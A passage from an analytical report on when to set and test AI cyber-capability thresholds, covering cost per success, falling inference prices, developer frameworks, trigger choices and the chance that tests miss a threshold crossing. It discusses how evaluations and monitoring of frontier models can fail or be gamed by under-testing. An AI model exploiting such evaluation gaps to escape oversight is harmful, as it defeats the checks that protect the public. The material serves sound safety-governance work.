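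Partial results can help evaluators decide whether to spend more, but they are hard to interpret. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, solved none of the long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, although it often completed an early stage. That could mean it was close to succeeding, or that it was too unreliable to finish at any budget. Running the unfinished attempts with larger budgets would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent gets further as the budget grows, the evaluator has a reason to continue.

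#### When to stop spending

Extra spending eventually stops being worthwhile. Ord marks the point at which a 10% increase in cost lengthens a model's time horizon by only 1%. Beyond that point, a tenfold budget would lengthen the horizon by at most about 26%, whereas at the rate AISI measured on cyber tasks, it would make the horizon about 4.5 times as long. Evaluators can therefore learn a good deal about whether to spend more from how fast results are still improving at the largest budget they have tried.

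AISI is developing what it calls minimum informative budgets, set by raising the budget until further increases no longer help the model solve harder tasks. It finds that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether an exploit runs. On HealthBench, a medical test that provides little such feedback, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

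A score can also stop rising because the test is too easy. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Spending $1,000 per task on that suite would reveal almost nothing more. Evaluators have to spend part of their money for looking ahead on building harder tests, such as the ranges with active defences that AISI is now developing.

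## When should assessment thresholds be set?

Preparation for a cheap attack has to start while the attack is still expensive. If safeguards take a year to prepare and must be ready before the cost per success falls to $10, and costs fall tenfold a year, the work has to begin when a success costs $100. AI developers have published capability thresholds for cyber, which are the levels of ability that commit them to further assessment or stronger safeguards. But they define these levels by what a model can do, regardless of cost.

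### How developers define cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets two cyber thresholds. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

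*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the thresholds the Forum's members were using in January 2026. The table summarizes those of the other five companies.

| Company | What a model at the threshold can do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
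| Anthropic (since replaced) | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Meta (first of three) | Take over a corporate network that follows best practice, without human help |
| Microsoft ("High") | Give less skilled attackers meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |

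Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Anthropic replaced its policy 11 days after the report came out. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyber.

None of these cyber definitions includes a cost per success, a test budget or an expected fall in price. OpenAI does consider cost earlier, when it chooses which types of risk to track. It tracks a risk only if, without frontier AI, the harm would be impossible at the same scale, by the same kind of attacker or for the same cost. But it doesn't list cost as a factor in deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, has three cyber tiers, and the upper two closely follow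 High and Critical. They don't mention prices either.

OpenAI's definition of its High threshold is too loose to establish whether the threshold covers cost. One could argue that it does so implicitly, since an attack that costs $20,000 is harder to scale than one that costs $2. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the definition vague, and adds that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automates their work.

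A price cut can also change the risk from a model that OpenAI has already assessed. OpenAI lists changes that call for a new assessment, such as releasing a model's weights or adding significant features. Its examples do not include price cuts, but the 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna's price in July let users make five times as many attempts for the same money.

### The timing rule

The lead time is how long safeguards or defences take to put in place once someone decides to act. Call it L, in years. If a capability costs C per success today and its cost falls by a factor of r each year, it will cost C ÷ rᴸ when the safeguards are ready. To keep that figure from dropping below the target price P, someone has to act no later than when:

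**cost per success today = P × rᴸ**

The formula has the same form as the one for test budgets, with a target price in place of the attacker's budget. For a target of $10, it gives these trigger costs:

| Annual reduction factor | Lead time of six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $17 | $30 | $90 |
| 10 | $32 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 32 | $57 | $320 | $10,240 |

A factor of 32 is a cautious assumption but not an absurd one. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a collection of general AI tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year. A weighted average excluding one extreme score level gives a factor of 27. Both are among the faster estimates, and neither comes from cyber tasks.

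A regulator that cautiously plans for costs to fall faster than they do will act too early. If costs fall by a factor of 10 a year and the regulator plans for 32, it will act about six months too early with a one-year lead time and a year too early with a two-year lead time. If it instead plans for 10 and the true factor is 32, its safeguards will be late. With a one-year lead time, a $100 capability will reach $10 in eight months, four months before the safeguards are ready.

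With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168 on Zero Energy. A planner who needs one year of lead time before that cost falls to $10 would still have almost three months before having to act if they assume it falls by a factor of 10 per year, but would already be late if they assume a factor of 32.

#### How long is the lead time?

OpenAI's recent experience suggests that a developer can sometimes strengthen its own safeguards within weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, and its *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release to 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. With a lead time of 27 days and prices falling by a factor of 10 per year, the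 trigger for a $10 target is only about $12.

That is probably the fast end of the range, because OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it released the first model it treated as High. Legislation and repairs to software that thousands of organisations have to update themselves take far longer, so each measure needs its own trigger. At a factor of 10, a regulator who needs two years has to start when the cost reaches $1,000, while a developer who needs a month could wait another 23 months.

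The lead time also has to cover the delay between tests. If evaluators test only every six months, they may learn almost six months late that the cost has fallen below the trigger. If costs fall by a factor of 10 each year, they would have to set the trigger at $316 instead of $100 to be sure of a full year's lead. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality work (Anthropic, 2026). At the same rate of decline, those three extra months require a trigger about 1.8 times as high.

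Anthropic's threshold for automated research already has a margin for cost. One way AI can meet the threshold is by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. An AI workforce that cost five times as much as the human one would count. If its cost then fell tenfold a year, it would match the human cost in about eight months. Anthropic doesn't describe the margin as an allowance for falling prices, but a similar clause would work for cyber.

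### Four possible triggers

A threshold could be based on the first success at any cost, success below a stated cost, the expected arrival of a capability in open-weight models, or the amount of training compute. The table shows when each would have triggered action on a capability like breaking into Zero Energy, assuming a $10 target, a one-year lead time and a factor of 10.

| Trigger | When to act |
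|---|---|
| First success at any cost | September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra |
| Success for $100 or less | About February 2027 |
| One year before open-weight models are likely to match GPT-6 Astra | January to April 2026 |
| Training compute | Before OpenAI trained the model, if the planned run was above the limit |

#### First success at any cost

A threshold can be set at the first demonstrated success, regardless of cost. This is the earliest sign that evaluators can observe directly, and using it doesn't require agreement on how fast prices will fall. It suits capabilities so harmful that even a few very expensive successes would be unacceptable. The published cyber thresholds are closest to this type because they describe abilities without mentioning cost.

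The main weakness of an "any cost" threshold is that it can require action years too soon. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost up to $20,000 for one critical flaw, and if that cost fell by a factor of 10 each year, it would take more than three years to reach $10. In practice, "any cost" is also limited to what evaluators were willing to spend, so a developer could delay reaching the threshold by testing less. OpenAI partly guards against this by testing a version that rarely refuses, at its strongest settings, and by treating the result as a minimum, but it does not commit to a minimum spend.

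#### Success below a stated cost

A cost limit separates the $20,000 attack from the $2 one, and a regulator can use the timing rule to decide where to set it. The rule also allows different limits for different measures, depending on how long each takes to implement.

A capability can go from impossible to affordable in a single release, so that nobody sees its cost fall past the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra then broke in at a median cost of $429. A two-year lead time would have required a limit of $1,000, and anyone who waited for the cost to fall below it would have had about 20 months left instead of 24.

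Sellers can also change prices overnight. Luna's 80% price cut equaled more than eight months of decline at a factor of 10 a year. If evaluators record the tokens used in each run, including the share billed at the cached rate, they can recalculate the cost per success after a price change without rerunning the test.

#### Expected arrival in open-weight models

A developer loses most of its control over who uses a capability once an open-weight model with the same capability is released, so that release is a natural deadline for defences that don't depend on the developer.

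Meeting the deadline may require forecasting a capability that no model has yet shown. If the capability lag is 4 to 7 months and the lead time is a year, defenders have to start preparing 5 to 8 months before a closed model first succeeds. If the lead time is three months, they could wait at least a month after that success. The forecast also depends on other companies' decisions, such as Moonshot's removal of cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

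#### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A regulator can limit it before training starts, when no model exists to test. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has proposed an international agreement based on such limits. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and oversight for those above 10²².

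Training compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown explain that greater efficiency lets more people afford to train a model of a given ability, and lets those who already spend heavily train better ones. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach dangerous capabilities first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare before those capabilities spread. A fixed compute threshold may cover the first model with a dangerous capability but miss later ones that reach the same level with less compute. If training efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year, one of the estimates Tadepalli cites, a developer will need only a tenth of the compute to match a given model after about 2.3 years.

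An attacker can also make up for a smaller model by letting it work for longer. In a study Ruiloba Portilla did during a MIRI fellowship, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute tenfold takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 25 times as much, but these two token counts differ only about 14-fold. The difference in cost is probably smaller still, since a smaller model usually costs less per token.

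If inference prices fall by a factor of 10 a year, the savings would offset a 14- to 25-fold increase in token use after 14 to 17 months. A user could then get today's performance at today's price from a model trained with a tenth of the compute. This holds only while extra tokens still improve scores, and in Ruiloba Portilla's data the scores levelled off in every period.

Small models also gain less from extra tokens on many hard tasks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger of two OpenAI open-weight models, trained with nine times the compute, gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one. If long cyberattacks are similar, it will be hard for small models to catch up by running longer, which supports Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that compute thresholds are still viable. Training small models on a larger model's answers is a more serious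 way to get around the thresholds. Cheap inference lowers the cost of producing those answers, though outsiders can't tell how much developers already train on them.

For cyber, compute is most useful for choosing which models to test. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests using a compute threshold to decide which models are in scope, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether its abilities have changed materially.

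### Will the tests notice the crossing?

A threshold gives no warning if the tests miss the model that crosses it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this risk mathematically. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity and give the tests a sensitivity, k, which can differ from one part of the scale to another. The evaluators' estimate of a model's danger is the most severe capability that any test detects. If k is constant and a model has gone a distance d past the threshold, then:

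**chance of missing the crossing = e^(−k × d)**

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and k is 0.5. A model that reaches 10 has an 8% chance of going undetected. If the evaluators have few tests for severe dangers, so that k drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to about 41%. Moving the threshold up to 8, where tests are scarce, raises it to 82%. Better tests at the lower levels would not help in that case, because they can't detect anything beyond the threshold.

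OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test could no longer measure further improvement. OpenAI also worried that the answers had leaked into training data. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company built a new test from 20 newer flaws and had experts assess the model against well-defended real software. The Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in many hardened systems, and good tests for these are the most expensive to build.

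Evaluators who test only for the most severe dangers would see little of the trend leading up to the threshold, and might conclude from the lack of results that the threshold was far away. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe capabilities. For cyber costs, the first group would show how fast prices are falling, and the second would reveal expensive capabilities before they become cheap.

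The percentages are only illustrative, because Bova and colleagues assume that tests never give false alarms and could not work out the sensitivity of any real set of tests. Their model is more useful for deciding where to add tests than for calculating the actual chance of missing a dangerous AI system.

### The costs of acting early and late

Restricting a model early can keep it from defenders. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, and planned to widen defenders' access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Small organisations are often the most exposed to cheap attacks, but the Frontier Model Forum says they may lack the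 staff to meet strict vetting requirements.

Developers also face delays and added expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes pausing some training for two weeks and keeping the company's largest planned run on hold for longer. Part of this was a response to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra had no role. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If inference prices fall by a factor of 10 a year, the decline offsets this added expense in about a month, so the delays are probably the greater burden.

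A developer that acts late on a closed model can often undo the mistake, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. One company's late decision may also weaken another's safeguards. For example, OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival.

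How cautious a regulator should be depends on how much harm acting too late does compared with acting too early. With a one-year lead time, planning for costs to fall 32-fold a year when they actually fall 10-fold means acting six months early. Planning for 10-fold when the true rate is 32-fold means acting four months late. If the two rates are equally likely, planning for 32-fold is better if a month of lateness does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a month of unnecessary restriction. If there is only a one-in-ten chance of the 32-fold rate, lateness has to be about 13 times as harmful. A ratio that high is plausible for an open-weight release but harder to defend for a closed model under close monitoring.

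When a model reaches an early threshold, a developer could give defenders access and keep stricter measures for later. Delaying defenders as long as attackers would waste much of the capability lag. If the lag is six months, defenders wait two months for access, and organisations take three months to install repairs, then only one month remains for finding the flaws. Giving defenders access immediately would leave three.

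### Acting on expected progress

Preparations that take a long time may need to start before a capability appears, and AI companies have begun to accept this in some cases. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' score on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. OpenAI's framework also commits the company to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

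Anthropic went further on 10 November 2026, declaring in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The threshold allows this because it applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate, and if the automation of research could plausibly account for much of the increase. Under the same policy, once the threshold is crossed, an outside reviewer must examine any risk report on such models from which Anthropic has removed important information.

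Anthropic's precedent, which concerns research rather than cyber, defines doubled progress as two years' worth in one. If prices also fell at double speed, a tenfold annual drop would become a hundredfold drop, and the trigger for a $10 target with a one-year lead time would rise from $100 to $1,000. This example is more a warning against planning on old rates than a forecast, because faster progress in capabilities need not speed up the fall in prices by the same amount.

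Expectations are harder to check than test results. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a safety buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but in 2024 the company acknowledged that it could not use its methods to predict confidently whether its tests provided one. A company could also choose whichever forecast suited it, declaring a threshold met to look responsible or putting off that declaration to avoid delay.

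Setting out a cyber threshold's assumptions in advance could reduce that freedom. The threshold might apply when a developer observes, or expects to observe within 12 months, that any model the public can use or download has a success rate of at least 50% on a named cyber range, at $10 or less per success. The developer would publish the current cost per success, the factor by which it assumes that cost will fall each year, and the date it expects the cost to reach $10. Outsiders could then compare each forecast with the next set of results, and a regulator could require a developer to assume a faster decline if costs had repeatedly fallen sooner than it forecast.
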